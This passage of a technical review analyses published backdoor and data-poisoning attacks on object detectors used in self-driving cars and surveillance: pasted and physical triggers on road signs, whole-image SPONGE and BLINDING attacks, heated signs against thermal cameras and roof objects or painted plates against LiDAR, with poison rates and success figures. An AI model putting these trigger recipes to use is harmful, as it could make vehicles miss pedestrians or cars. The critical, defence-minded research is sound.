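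To narrow this gap, Doan and colleagues developed MORPHING. As Dunnett and colleagues describe it, the method divides a training image into a grid and adds objects carrying the trigger to the empty squares. The objects come from a prepared collection that includes images of the physical trigger, so the detector partly learns how the real trigger looks on camera. Because detectors learn from every object in an image, one photograph of a quiet road can also supply several poisoned examples.

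Doan and colleagues published demonstration videos in which detectors misclassify stop, give way, keep left and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In a second set, the detectors miss signs that carry the trigger. The researchers also report that the method works with annotations that look correct, and with triggers that are invisible in the training images, without weakening the effect of the real trigger.

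Dunnett and colleagues object that MORPHING needs a separate collection of objects and scenes with enough empty space. A crowded street has little free space. Because of these requirements, a reviewer can look for oddities such as a road sign in the middle of a field, or the same cut-out sign in many unrelated scenes. An attacker who chose only plausible positions would be harder to catch but would have fewer places to put the object.

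Doan and colleagues released their videos, so other researchers can test attacks on the same real signs. Dunnett and colleagues did this in *BadDet+*, using the Physical Traffic Sign Dataset, the traffic-sign part of the collection.

### Four detectors and one blue square

Dunnett and colleagues pasted a blue square onto signs in the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs. They trained separate detectors with the square high on the sign, low on it, and in both places. They tested the detectors on other Mapillary images with pasted squares and on Doan and colleagues' signs, which carry a physical square.

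*BadDet+* tested Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detectors FCOS and YOLOv5, and the transformer-based DINO against attacks including BadDet's misclassification attack, Luo and colleagues' zero-size boxes, MORPHING, and a new attack also called BadDet+. It tested Cheng and colleagues' background triggers only on COCO, with pasted triggers.

The training set for signs was small. Dunnett and colleagues left out every image that contained a sign in the dataset's catch-all "other" class. They say elsewhere that 50 images are about 2% of what remained, which implies roughly 2,500 images.

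The trigger was also small. Each side of the square was a tenth of the object's shorter side, within limits of 4 and 24 pixels, so on a sign 100 pixels wide and high it covers 1% of the area. Its colour made little difference. In tests with the paper's own attack, most of the green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares worked at least as well as the blue one.

### One sign with two labels

Their first criticism is that the attack success rate (ASR) ignores double labels, so they report it alongside the true detection rate (TDR).

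Together, the two figures limit how often the false label could have replaced the true one. Suppose a detector reports the attacker's class for 80% of signs and the true class for 30%. At most 30% of signs can have both labels, so at least 50% have only the false one. The true class is missing from 70% of signs, so at most 70% can have only the false one. The last column below applies this calculation to the filmed signs. The ASR and TDR are averages over the three arrangements of the square.

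| Detector | Attack | ASR | TDR | False label replaced the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 94.1% | 99.0% | 0–1% |
| Faster R-CNN | MORPHING | 75.7% | 84.0% | 0–16% |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 89.8% | 26.8% | 63–73% |
| FCOS | BadDet | 79.8% | 81.2% | 0–19% |
| FCOS | MORPHING | 76.7% | 82.7% | 0–17% |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 85.2% | 44.4% | 41–56% |
| DINO | BadDet | 79.8% | 22.2% | 58–78% |
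| DINO | MORPHING | 42.1% | 34.3% | 8–42% |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 81.5% | 18.5% | 63–81% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet | 82.1% | 21.8% | 60–78% |
| YOLOv5 | MORPHING | 73.7% | 30.1% | 44–70% |
| YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 67.7% | 30.9% | 37–68% |

BadDet's attack on Faster R-CNN has the highest ASR in the table, but the detector still reported the true class for 99% of the signs. The attack almost always added a second label instead of replacing the true one. On DINO and YOLOv5, the same attack had a lower ASR but replaced the true label on more than half of the signs.

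A second, false label may still override the true one if the car's software acts on the more confident label, or if its non-maximum suppression (NMS) compares boxes of different classes. TDR doesn't measure which label had the higher confidence. The 99% therefore means that the attack failed to suppress the true class, but it doesn't guarantee that a car would stop.

The result also casts doubt on the similar ASR of about 93% that *TransCAB* reported for misclassification on Faster R-CNN without giving a TDR.

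Dunnett and colleagues attribute the difference between detectors to how they train. Faster R-CNN and FCOS match several overlapping predictions to each object, so the false annotation influences each prediction less and some still give the true class. DINO matches each object to a single prediction. The paper says YOLOv5 does too, but YOLOv5 actually trains several predictions per object. Their other explanation, which fits YOLOv5 better, is that its loss function penalises even a modest score for the true class when the annotation gives a different one, while the loss in FCOS and DINO gives such scores less weight. The detectors differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't confirm either explanation.

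### Do pasted triggers work on real signs after all?

BadDet's results on DINO and YOLOv5 are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that pasted triggers fail outdoors. The training images contained only pasted squares, yet real squares caused these detectors to replace the true label on most of the filmed signs. BadDet also had a higher attack success rate than MORPHING on all four detectors.

The amount of poisoned data may be part of the explanation. Dunnett and colleagues used the original papers' default poison rates, which for BadDet's misclassification attack meant poisoning 30% of images. A plain blue square is also easier to imitate digitally than a printed shirt. MORPHING may have performed worse on a new dataset because it depends on how much empty space the scenes contain.

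The same experiments support Doan and colleagues in another respect. On three of the four detectors, BadDet's ASR was clearly lower for real squares than for pasted ones. On YOLOv5, for example, it fell from 97% to 82%. MORPHING's ASR rose on every detector:

| Detector | BadDet, pasted | BadDet, real | MORPHING, pasted | MORPHING, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7% | 94.1% | 70.6% | 75.7% |
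| FCOS | 93.3% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 76.7% |
| DINO | 94.1% | 79.8% | 22.3% | 42.1% |
| YOLOv5 | 96.6% | 82.1% | 66.4% | 73.7% |

One would expect this if the detector learns from MORPHING how the real trigger looks. The two test sets also contain different signs at different distances, which could explain some of the change, but these differences would affect both attacks, and only MORPHING consistently improved.

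### A very low mAP can hide a failed attack

The second criticism concerns the use of mean average precision (mAP) to measure disappearance, as Luo and colleagues did. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack on COCO, they measured both mAP and ASR:

| Detector | mAP on triggered images | Triggered objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8 | 44.4% |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 28.7% |
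| DINO | 0.2 | 97.9% |

Both detectors had an mAP below 5, but DINO missed nearly all the triggered objects, while FCOS still found about 71% of them. The duplicate and phantom boxes that this attack produces probably account for part of FCOS's low mAP. The mAP and ASR columns also come from slightly different tests. Every object carried a trigger in the images used for mAP, while only one object per image did in those used for ASR. That difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two measures on FCOS and almost none on DINO.

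The re-test did not closely replicate the original attack. Faster R-CNN's mAP on clean images fell by only half a point in Luo and colleagues' experiment, but it fell from 37.0 to 20.4 in the re-test, which any buyer would notice. Dunnett and colleagues give the original poison rate as 25%, whereas Luo and colleagues' paper gives it as 5%. If the re-test used 25%, that could explain the larger drop. The argument against mAP still holds, but the ASRs are weaker evidence of how well the attack works at its published settings.

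### Triggers that change size and place

Their third criticism is that earlier tests kept the trigger's size or position fixed. The background triggers of Cheng and colleagues, for example, worked less well when scaled to each object. Varying the trigger's size during training raised the ASR with scaled triggers from 38% to 62% on Faster R-CNN, from 33% to 55% on FCOS and from 32% to 80% on DINO. On DINO, however, mAP on clean images was only 38.5, compared with 50.4 for the clean model.

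Position mattered more for some detectors than for others. Dunnett and colleagues tested this on the Mapillary signs by placing the pasted square at random in both training and testing. When the attacker deleted the boxes of triggered signs, the disappearance ASR fell from 65% with fixed positions to 17% with random ones on YOLOv5, and from 59% to 28% on FCOS. On DINO it fell only from 94% to 87%.

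The training images for these models had the square in many places, so the test measures how well a detector can learn a trigger that moves, not what happens when an attacker puts a sticker in a new position. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing that with DETR. They put the trigger in one corner of the training images and found that the backdoor worked only about 4% of the time on average across 144 positions in the image.

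A defender who suspects a particular sticker should therefore test it at several sizes and in several places on the object, because a single negative result may only mean that the sticker was in the wrong spot.

### Changing the training as well as the data

BadDet+, the new attack, requires the attacker to control training. The attacker adds a penalty to the loss only when a predicted box closely overlaps a triggered object and still gives the object's true class a high score. The penalty grows with that score. Once it has suppressed the true class, the ordinary loss trains the detector to report either the attacker's class or background, so the same penalty works for both misclassification and disappearance.

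The main experiments used a poison rate of 50%. In a separate test, the ASR rose steadily as the poison rate went from 1% to 30%, and peaked between 30% and 75%. Few data suppliers could contribute half of a client's training images, but an attacker who runs the training could poison that many, because the customer receives the finished model and may never see the training images. The extra calculations also added at most about 12 minutes to each pass through COCO, so a customer would be unlikely to notice the attack from the training time.

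On COCO images with pasted triggers, BadDet+ made detectors misclassify at least 97% of triggered objects. The detectors still reported the true class for at most about 3% of them, compared with 45% to 76% under BadDet. The disappearance version hid 97% to 98% of objects.

Dunnett and colleagues say the penalty achieved this without a significant loss of mAP. That is fair for FCOS and Faster R-CNN, which lost about a point. But DINO lost nearly six points, falling from 50.4 to between 44 and 45, and a customer who knew its published score would have reason to question the drop.

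Real squares were less effective. The table shows how often each disappearance attack hid the filmed signs:

| Detector | Zero-size boxes | Deleted boxes | MORPHING | BadDet+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 62.0% |
| FCOS | 15.4% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 59.6% |
| DINO | 27.1% | 70.3% | 54.9% | 85.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 38.1% | 35.5% | 50.7% | 65.6% |

Some of these may be signs that a clean detector would also have missed. BadDet+ hid 93% to 98% of signs in the Mapillary images with pasted squares, so the attack was considerably less effective with a real object as the trigger, even though the attacker had full control of the training.

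Controlling the training did not always help, either. For misclassification on YOLOv5, BadDet had a higher ASR and a lower TDR than BadDet+ on the filmed signs. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5's loss already suppresses the true class enough, so the extra penalty in BadDet+ only disrupts training.

### Is poisoned data enough by itself?

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that without control of the training, disappearance attacks are "consistently unreliable" and misclassification works only in limited settings. Ma and colleagues, with their T-shirt, and Zhao and colleagues, with their umbrella, reported much higher success from poisoned data alone. The table compares their disappearance attacks with the deleted boxes in the re-test:

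| Trigger | Trigger in the training images | Detectors | ASR on filmed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear T-shirt on a person | Filmed | YOLOv3, YOLOv4, CenterNet | 98–99% on average |
| Bear T-shirt on a person | Filmed | Faster R-CNN | 14% on average |
| Umbrella above a person | Already in the photographs | YOLOv3, YOLOv8 | 92–100% |
| Blue square on a road sign | Pasted | Faster R-CNN, FCOS, DINO, YOLOv5 | 0.5–70% |

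The word "consistently" is too strong even for Dunnett and colleagues' own results. On DINO, deleting boxes hid 94% of the signs with pasted squares and 70% of those with real squares. It also left mAP on clean sign images at 56.3, compared with 53.2 after BadDet+. On COCO, deleting boxes hid 97% of objects from DINO but lowered its mAP by 12 points.

The evidence is stronger for the other two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS, where more poisoned data apparently does not solve the problem. Raising the poison rate did not fix the older disappearance attacks, because any gain in ASR came with a loss of ordinary accuracy. For misclassification, both detectors still produced some double labels at a 100% poison rate.

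The conflicting results for YOLO are harder to explain. Deleting boxes from the training annotations hid people from YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv8 almost every time, but hid only 36% of the filmed signs from YOLOv5. One obvious difference is the size of the trigger. The shirt covers most of the wearer's upper body, and the umbrella counts as a trigger only if its box is wider than the person's, while the blue square covers about 1% of a sign.

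The attacks also had different aims. Ma and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues wanted to hide only people. Dunnett and colleagues tested disappearance attacks meant to hide objects of any class, so the detector had to learn to ignore every class when a few blue pixels were present. They did not test the easier case of hiding a single class, which is what an attacker using a shirt or uniform as a trigger would want.

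These differences probably matter even before a camera is involved. When squares were pasted into both the training and test images, deleting boxes from the annotations hid 65% of signs from YOLOv5, so the change to a real trigger cannot explain the remaining failures. Using a real trigger then lowered the attack success rate to 36%.

Other experiments with YOLOv5 suggest that a large trigger is not enough. With the basic backdoor of Qian and colleagues, trained on images with a shirt's printed face digitally pasted in, the detector missed the wearer of the real shirt in only 3% to 22% of frames. MORPHING used a small trigger but included images of the real object, and it hid 51% of the filmed signs from YOLOv5, compared with 36% for deleting boxes. It also lowered mAP on clean images by about 15 points, so it was not very stealthy.

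The researchers also disagree about why some detectors are easier to attack. Detectors train on far more background than objects. *TransCAB* argues that this imbalance makes disappearance easier on one-stage detectors, because the unlabelled wearer can appear in many background examples. Dunnett and colleagues argue that it makes disappearance harder, because the poisoned examples are so outnumbered by the others. Each explanation fits its own paper's results. Both effects may exist, since a large, distinctive trigger could stand out from the rest of the background while a tiny one could get lost in it, but neither paper tested this.

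The studies agree more closely on Faster R-CNN. Deleting boxes rarely hid the shirt's wearer or the filmed signs, so neither a large trigger nor real footage was enough to make data poisoning reliable. With control of training, Ma and colleagues hid the wearer 94% of the time, while BadDet+ hid 62% of the signs. Both attacks used the same access and detector, so the gap probably has to do with the trigger and how it appeared in training. Separating these factors would require training the same detector on filmed and pasted versions of one trigger, each in a large and a small size.

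## A basketball or a mug that affects the whole image

In most of the attacks so far, the trigger affects only the object that carries it. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to fail across the whole image when a single trigger appeared anywhere in it. One version, SPONGE, floods the output with false detections. The other, BLINDING, makes the detector treat everything as background. BadDet's global misclassification attack had also used one trigger per image, but to change the objects' classes rather than to make the output useless.

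### How SPONGE and BLINDING work

In both versions, the attacker must control the training process. The attacker puts the trigger into 10% of the training images, leaves the annotations correct, and adds a second term to the loss that rewards bad results on those images.

Detectors score how likely each region of an image is to contain an object of any kind. SPONGE raises this score, so patches of empty road become candidate objects. It also raises the candidates' class confidence above the threshold and shrinks their boxes to reduce overlap. BLINDING lowers the object score everywhere and spreads the class probabilities evenly, so no class has high confidence.

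Shrinking the boxes also slows the detector, because non-maximum suppression (NMS) works fastest when it can delete many boxes early. If 1,000 boxes form ten tight clusters of 100, NMS keeps one box per cluster and finishes after about 5,500 comparisons. If none of the boxes overlap, it can't delete any and needs about 500,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, although the paper calls this growth factorial.

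On one graphics card, SPONGE increased YOLOv5's processing time from 6.3 to 137.5 milliseconds per image, and Faster R-CNN's from 94 to 864. A car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres in 864 milliseconds. YOLOv5 became about 20 times slower on the two graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues summarise the slowdown as 7 to 10 times, but they average over three processors, and the slowest dominates the result. Detectors without NMS, such as DETR, should avoid this delay, and other systems can limit it by capping the number of boxes that enter NMS.

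### Results with a pasted trigger

In the main tests, the trigger was a half-transparent chessboard pasted at a random position, covering 1/64 of the image. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) without and with the trigger:

| Detector and dataset | Clean model | SPONGE | BLINDING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 37.4 → 33.2 | 35.8 → 0.4 | 36.0 → 6.6 |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 35.3 → 32.6 | 34.5 → 2.1 | 34.1 → 8.5 |
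| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 49.8 → 46.6 | 47.9 → 0.6 | 48.2 → 11.1 |
| YOLOv5, VOC | 52.7 → 50.3 | 50.4 → 3.6 | 50.1 → 13.5 |

False detections lower mAP only if they rank above correct ones. SPONGE's near-zero mAP scores therefore mean that the false boxes had high confidence, the detector missed the real objects, or both.

The detectors still found some objects under BLINDING. These scores average over several IoU thresholds, some of them strict. At the common threshold of 0.5, YOLOv5 still had an mAP of 28.4 on triggered VOC images, compared with 77.2 for a clean model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detectors missed most objects, which is plausible, but they don't report an attack success rate (ASR) for these tests. A low mAP can also come from duplicate or misplaced boxes, as the re-test by Dunnett and colleagues showed.

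Zhang and colleagues did not test either attack with poisoned data alone. They included BadDet's global misclassification attack, which needs no control of training. It lowered mAP on triggered COCO images to about 14 for both detectors. An attacker who supplies only data can therefore seriously degrade detection across a whole image, though less than SPONGE does.

### A real basketball in front of the camera

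Zhang and colleagues used a basketball as a physical trigger. They first trained YOLOv5 with fixed patterns, including one picture of a basketball, and found that the patterns worked poorly in front of a camera when the distance or angle changed.

Making the trigger more robust required training images of many slightly different basketballs. An image-generating model supplied these without new photographs by editing a ball into each scene, so the ball's appearance varied with the surroundings. The detector had to learn what the balls had in common, because no single pixel pattern appeared in all the poisoned images.

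They filmed 100 consecutive frames at each of five distances, from 1 to 5 metres, and five angles, from 15° to 165°. The table lists the success rates in the paper's order, which presumably runs from near to far and from one side to the other:

| Test | Training images | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | One fixed picture | 53.9% | 90.1% | 39.6% | 4.6% | 0% | 37.6% |
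| Distance | Varied balls | 53.7% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 86.7% | 40.5% | 75.0% |
| Angle | One fixed picture | 15.0% | 54.8% | 95.0% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 47.9% |
| Angle | Varied balls | 58.5% | 85.0% | 91.5% | 86.3% | 60.0% | 76.3% |

The varied images probably helped, but the comparison also changed the trigger object. The detector trained on varied balls was tested with a real basketball, while the fixed patterns were apparently printed patches. Unlike a ball, a flat print looks narrower from the side, so the object itself may explain part of the improvement, especially in the angle test.

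The paper also doesn't define a successful frame or specify whether the rates refer to SPONGE or BLINDING. The reported percentages have two decimal places, so they can't be simple counts out of 100 frames. Zhang and colleagues published videos of both attacks with an ordinary basketball, which at least show that each can work in front of a camera.

A 5-metre range matters less here than it did for the T-shirt, because the trigger and the victim don't have to be in the same place. A ball next to a fixed camera could hide someone standing 30 metres away. A moving car is harder to attack this way, because at 50 km/h it covers the last 5 metres before a roadside ball in about a third of a second. The failure would be brief unless the trigger moved with the car.

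### Scaling the trigger to the object

Qian and colleagues had proposed a simpler way to handle distance in 2023. They scaled the trigger to each person's box instead of pasting it onto everyone at the same size, so it shrank with distance as a real print does.

In tests on COCO with pasted triggers, the scaled trigger reached an ASR of 85.9%, while fixed triggers between 20 and 120 pixels wide reached only 31% to 50%. The poison rate was 10%, measured as a share of annotated boxes rather than images. With 1% of boxes poisoned, the scaled trigger still worked 57.5% of the time.

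The scaling needs only poisoned images and annotations. Qian and colleagues also changed the training procedure, which requires the attacker to control training. They calculated the pixel noise that would most weaken the trigger and trained the detector to respond to the trigger despite that noise. This made the backdoor more tolerant of blur and changes in light. At one level of simulated motion blur, for example, the ASR was 34% with the extra training and 21% without it. Under milder blur, both were around 80%.

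The videos of a real shirt did not isolate the effect of scaling, so it is unclear how well a data supplier's attack would work with scaled triggers alone.

### How far from its training position a trigger works

Distance changes a trigger's position in the image as well as its size. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of position in DETR before designing their own attack, DETOUR. They pasted a small random pattern into the top-left corner of some training images and relabeled every object in those images as "person". They then moved the pattern across 640 × 640 pixel test images in steps of 50 pixels and averaged the ASR over all 144 positions (12 × 12).

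For patterns 10 to 40 pixels wide, the average success rate was about 4%, equivalent to succeeding every time at six of the 144 positions and never at the others. The backdoor was much more reliable close to the trained corner. A 50-pixel pattern averaged 5.9% over the full grid, but about 83% when it moved by no more than 30 pixels. Liu and colleagues call this the "trigger radiating effect".

The effect covers a small area. A 50-pixel pattern that moves 30 pixels right and down still overlaps its original position. Liu and colleagues report that larger triggers work better near the corner, with average ASRs rising from 12.8% for a 10-pixel pattern to 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. But the test was easier for larger patterns, because each pattern had to stay within the same 80-pixel square, where the largest could move only 30 pixels and the smallest could move 70.

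Training with the trigger in two places raised the grid average to between 17% and 47%, depending on the places. When the two places were far apart, the trigger still rarely worked at positions far from both. An attacker who wants the trigger to work anywhere therefore has to vary its position much more during training.

The pattern's size also affected how often it worked. A pattern trained at 50 pixels worked 87% of the time at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. A mug that is 50 pixels wide at 2 metres from the camera is only 10 pixels wide at 10 metres.

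### DETOUR and the photographs of a mug

DETOUR combines these kinds of variation. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from several angles and pasted the photographs into training images at varying sizes and positions. They compared the result with a fixed patch that always appeared in the top-left corner during training. In the tests, both triggers were 50 pixels wide:

| Intended error | Fixed patch, corner | Fixed patch, 144 positions | Mug, corner | Mug, 144 positions |
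|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object becomes a person | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| Every object gets the next class on the list | 84.8% | 7.3% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| False objects of a chosen class | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| False objects of any class | 100% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| One class disappears | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Every object disappears | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |
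| Average | 94.4% | 20.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% |

In the corner, the fixed patch worked as well as the mug, but it rarely worked elsewhere, so varied training solved the position problem for pasted triggers.

Liu and colleagues aimed for a practical physical attack but reported no test with a real mug in front of a camera. They pasted photographs of the mug into existing images for both training and testing. Doan and colleagues had found that attacks that worked with pasted triggers did not reliably work with real ones outdoors.

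The tests also provide little evidence about distance. Besides 50 pixels, Liu and colleagues tried only 70, at which the grid average was 87.4%. This change in size is equivalent to moving the mug from 2 metres away to about 1.4. They did not report whether varied training also makes the backdoor respond to a mug 10 or 20 pixels wide, sizes at which the earlier pattern had failed.

The figures also depend on how the paper counts successes. According to the formulas in its appendix, a misclassification attack succeeds on an image if the detector gives at least one object the wrong class. An attack meant to produce false objects of any class succeeds if at least one detection doesn't match an annotated object, so a clean detector's ordinary mistakes would count too. This may be why the fixed patch scored 58.3% across the grid on that goal. The disappearance results are more convincing because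 the detector must miss every targeted object in the image for the attack to succeed.

The dataset is also somewhat in doubt. Liu and colleagues report training on COCO's 118,000 images, but ten passes through the training data took less than 13 minutes. That would mean processing about 1,500 images a second on a single graphics card, which is implausibly fast for DETR. The class names, such as "aeroplane" and "motorbike", are also those of PASCAL VOC, a much smaller dataset with 20 classes instead of 80. If the results come from VOC, they may not hold for the more crowded scenes in COCO.

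For five of the six goals, mAP on clean images at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was between 70.0 and 72.2, close to the clean model's 72.2. For the sixth, false objects of any class, it fell to 64.4, a drop that a buyer could notice.

### Which attacks need control of training

Liu and colleagues assume a malicious model provider with full control. Yet their method trains DETR with its ordinary loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned images, so the backdoor comes from the images and annotations. To make every object disappear, for instance, the attacker deletes all annotations from images that contain the mug. This achieves the aim of BLINDING more simply.

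The amount of poisoned data is a greater obstacle for a supplier. DETOUR used poison rates of 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance.

| Attack | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| SPONGE and BLINDING, including the basketball version | Training control |
| BadDet's global misclassification | Poisoned images and annotations |
| Scaled trigger of Qian and colleagues | Poisoned images and annotations |
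| The same trigger with training against noise | Training control |
| DETOUR | Tested with training control; poisoned data might be enough, but only in very large amounts |

A data supplier could also edit varied basketballs into images. Combined with false annotations, these edits might produce a robust physical trigger without any change to the training procedure, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination.

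### Whole-image and local failures in operation

A failure that affects the whole image can do more harm each time it occurs than one that hides a single object. A car that misses a pedestrian because of a T-shirt still detects the other pedestrians and the vehicles ahead, but if a basketball triggers BLINDING, it may miss all of them at once. A large number of false detections could make the car brake hard on a motorway, and the extra processing time would delay its response to real obstacles.

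Such failures are usually easier to notice, however. SPONGE abruptly increases both the number of boxes and the processing time, so a simple limit on either could raise an alarm. BLINDING is obvious on a busy street, because twenty road users can't all vanish between one frame and the next. A car that recognises the fault can slow down or hand over control. These checks are unlikely to catch a local failure, because one missing person barely changes the number of boxes.

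BLINDING would be much harder to notice in a quiet place. A camera in an empty warehouse reports no objects for most of the night, so an intruder carrying the trigger would produce the output the guards expect. In this setting, the whole-image attack is as hard to notice as the T-shirt attack. If the detector normally reports a known object that is always in view, such as a parked forklift, a periodic check for that object could reveal the failure.

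Zhang and colleagues argue that local attacks are easier to trace because the trigger is close to the error, whereas a basketball at the edge of the frame may have no obvious connection to a missing car in the middle. If an investigator has video in which the failure starts when the ball enters the picture and stops when it leaves, comparing the frames just before and after each change should suggest that the ball is the cause.

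The variation that makes these triggers robust also makes accidental activation more likely. A backdoor that responds to many different basketballs, anywhere in the image, may also respond to a child's ball on the pavement. Zhang and colleagues don't report how their detector reacted to other balls. This breadth also helps testers, because placing a suspected object in view once or twice may be enough to activate the backdoor.

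Whole-image backdoors may also be detectable before anyone sees the trigger. Wang and colleagues found that these backdoors change how often a detector proposes each class, even on clean images. By comparing those proportions with the class frequencies in the training data, they distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with an average accuracy of 97%. An earlier scanner, which looks for a small trigger that turns one class into another, did no better than chance on the same models.

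## Triggers for thermal cameras and LiDAR

The attacks described so far target colour cameras, but security systems and self-driving cars often add sensors that work in the dark. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off and produces a greyscale image in which warmer surfaces look brighter. Most of the pattern on a printed shirt disappears in this image, so a trigger has to stand out by its temperature.

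LiDAR sends out laser pulses and records where they bounce back. This produces a point cloud, in which each point has a 3D position and a reflection strength. Annotations mark objects in the cloud with 3D boxes. A LiDAR trigger is an object whose shape or surface returns a distinctive cluster of points.

### A heated sign that hides cars from a thermal camera

*Physical Backdoor* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tests what it describes as the first backdoors in thermal detectors. The attacker supplies poisoned images and annotations but does not control the training. The trigger is a signboard with an electric heater behind it, which costs less than $5 to make and has a remote control.

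To simulate the sign in training images, the researchers measured how their camera converts temperature into brightness on a scale from 0 to 255:

brightness = 0.00014221 × T⁴ − 15.476

A surface at 26.6°C has a brightness of about 56 (dark grey), and one at 36.8°C has a brightness of about 245 (nearly white). An evenly heated sign therefore looks like a plain grey block, which is easy to imitate digitally.

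Yin and colleagues used the sign in two attacks:

- **Object-affecting attack:** The attacker pastes a trigger inside the box of every car in an image, scaled to the size of the box. The attacker then deletes the cars' annotations or changes their class to "person".
- **Range-affecting attack:** The attacker pastes one trigger into the image, in the form of a pole or street sign, and falsifies the annotation of every car whose centre lies within a set distance of it.

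The range attack measures distance in pixels. If the trigger is at (300, 200) and the radius is 150, a car centred at (400, 300) is 141 pixels away and loses its correct annotation. A car at (420, 300) is 156 pixels away and keeps it. A car parked far behind the sign can therefore be in range while one close to the camera and a few metres to the side is not.

In digital tests on YOLOv5 with a 20% poison rate, the object attack made the detector report up to 98.21% of cars as people, and the disappearance version reached 98.54%. The misclassification attack still succeeded 92.5% of the time at a 5% poison rate and 85.3% at 2%, but only 52.8% at 1%. Faster R-CNN was somewhat more resistant, with an attack success rate of 90% on the same dataset.

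The range attack reached 96.6% with a radius of 150 pixels. Doubling the radius raised this to 98.2%, but average precision on clean images then fell by 32 points for people and 16 for cars, which any buyer would notice.

Yin and colleagues counted only cars that the backdoored detector had found without the trigger, so the attack success rate (ASR) excludes cars the detector would have missed anyway. But they did not report a true detection rate (TDR), so some cars may have carried both labels.

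### Switching the backdoor on by temperature

The attacker can also make the backdoor respond only when the sign is hot, or only when it is cold. When Yin and colleagues included triggers only at the chosen temperature in the training data, triggers at other temperatures still activated the backdoor more than half the time. They therefore added correctly annotated images of triggers at the wrong temperature. These contrast examples serve the same purpose as the black and yellow bear shirts in the T-shirt attack.

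They tested the object attack in a car park, filming from a moving vehicle. For the range attack, they used a fixed roadside camera in a car park and at a traffic intersection. They pooled the results from these two places, so there is no separate success rate for the intersection.

| Attack | Trigger setting | Cars reported as people | Cars that disappeared | Same errors at the wrong temperature or out of range |
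|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, car park | 26.6°C or below | 97.8% | 98.4% | 5.8% and 8.7% |
| Object, car park | 36.8°C or above | 97.3% | 95.7% | 6.5% and 9.4% |
| Range, both places | 26.6°C, radius 400 pixels | 94.3% | 95.6% | 7.0% and 6.6% |
| Range, both places | 36.8°C, radius 600 pixels | 97.0% | 97.9% | 5.1% and 6.4% |

The results show that temperature can switch a backdoor on and off in front of a real camera, but they are weaker evidence that the attack would work in a new place. The team filmed the object attack along a single route. In the range attack, neither the sign nor the camera moved, so the detector may have learned to ignore cars in one part of the image rather than cars near the sign. Liu and colleagues found that a trigger trained in one corner of the image rarely worked elsewhere. The larger radius also covers much of the scene, since the images are only 1,420 by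 1,080 pixels.

In the car park experiment, the backdoored models' accuracy on clean images was 3 to 9 points higher than that of the model without a backdoor. A backdoor should not improve a detector, so the comparison is probably noisy. The team kept only a tenth of the 788 clean images, about 79, for validation.

### Three ways to attack LiDAR

In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) hid a car by putting a large object on its roof. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026) replaced the large object with a small painted plate. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li used a ball-shaped cluster of reflectors and left the annotations unchanged. None of these attacks requires the attacker to control training.

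| Trigger | What the attacker needs | Change to annotations | Poison rate | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag or ball on a car's roof | To supply annotated scans and know the detector's design | Deletes the car's box, or adds fake vehicles without boxes | 14% | Yes, at 5 to 30 metres |
| Painted plate on a car's rear window | To poison a public dataset and know the laser's wavelength | Deletes or shrinks the car's box | 15% | Yes, about 500 recordings |
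| Cluster of reflectors | To add scans to the training data | None | 0.5% | No |

### A cargo bag on the roof

Zhang and colleagues chose the roof because nothing blocks the sensor's view of it. They trained their own copy of the detector and searched for the spot where an object most changed the network's internal representation of the car. In simulation, a ball with a radius of 0.4 metres placed at that spot hid 92% of cars, compared with 74% when it was placed at random on the roof. A ball half that size hid 71% at the chosen spot.

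They then drove a car with a LiDAR sensor towards a parked Honda. The backdoored detector missed the Honda in 96% of 187 scans when it had a cargo bag on its roof, and in 97% of 130 scans when it had an exercise ball. When the car was moving, the detector missed it in 95% of scans.

A car without a box is easy to spot in a point cloud, so Zhang and colleagues developed a version of the attack that leaves real cars correctly annotated. They added fake vehicles that carry the trigger and have no box. Each fake is a cluster of points that the network represents much like a car but that looks like clutter to a person. When 50 people looked for vehicles in the poisoned scans, they recognised the fakes in only 13.5% of observations. The attack still hid the real Honda in 94% of scans with the bag and 89% with the ball.

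Only the basic version of the attack in this study falsifies annotations, although Parsons and Li list the whole study in that category. The version with fake vehicles is a form of clean-annotation poisoning, because a reviewer would see a box around every real car and none around the clutter.

### A painted plate disguised as a decal

*MOBA* uses a metal plate of about 20 × 30 centimetres, covered with "Baby on Board" stickers and mounted on a vehicle's rear window. Glass returns few laser points, so a reflective plate stands out there. The plate is coated with titanium dioxide paint, which scatters laser light in many directions, whereas bare metal reflects most of the light in one direction, often away from the sensor.

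In the tests with real plates, the ASR for shrinking a car's box was 95.9% with the paint, 78.4% with copper and 37.3% with aluminium. Paper versions that looked similar reached 46% to 51%.

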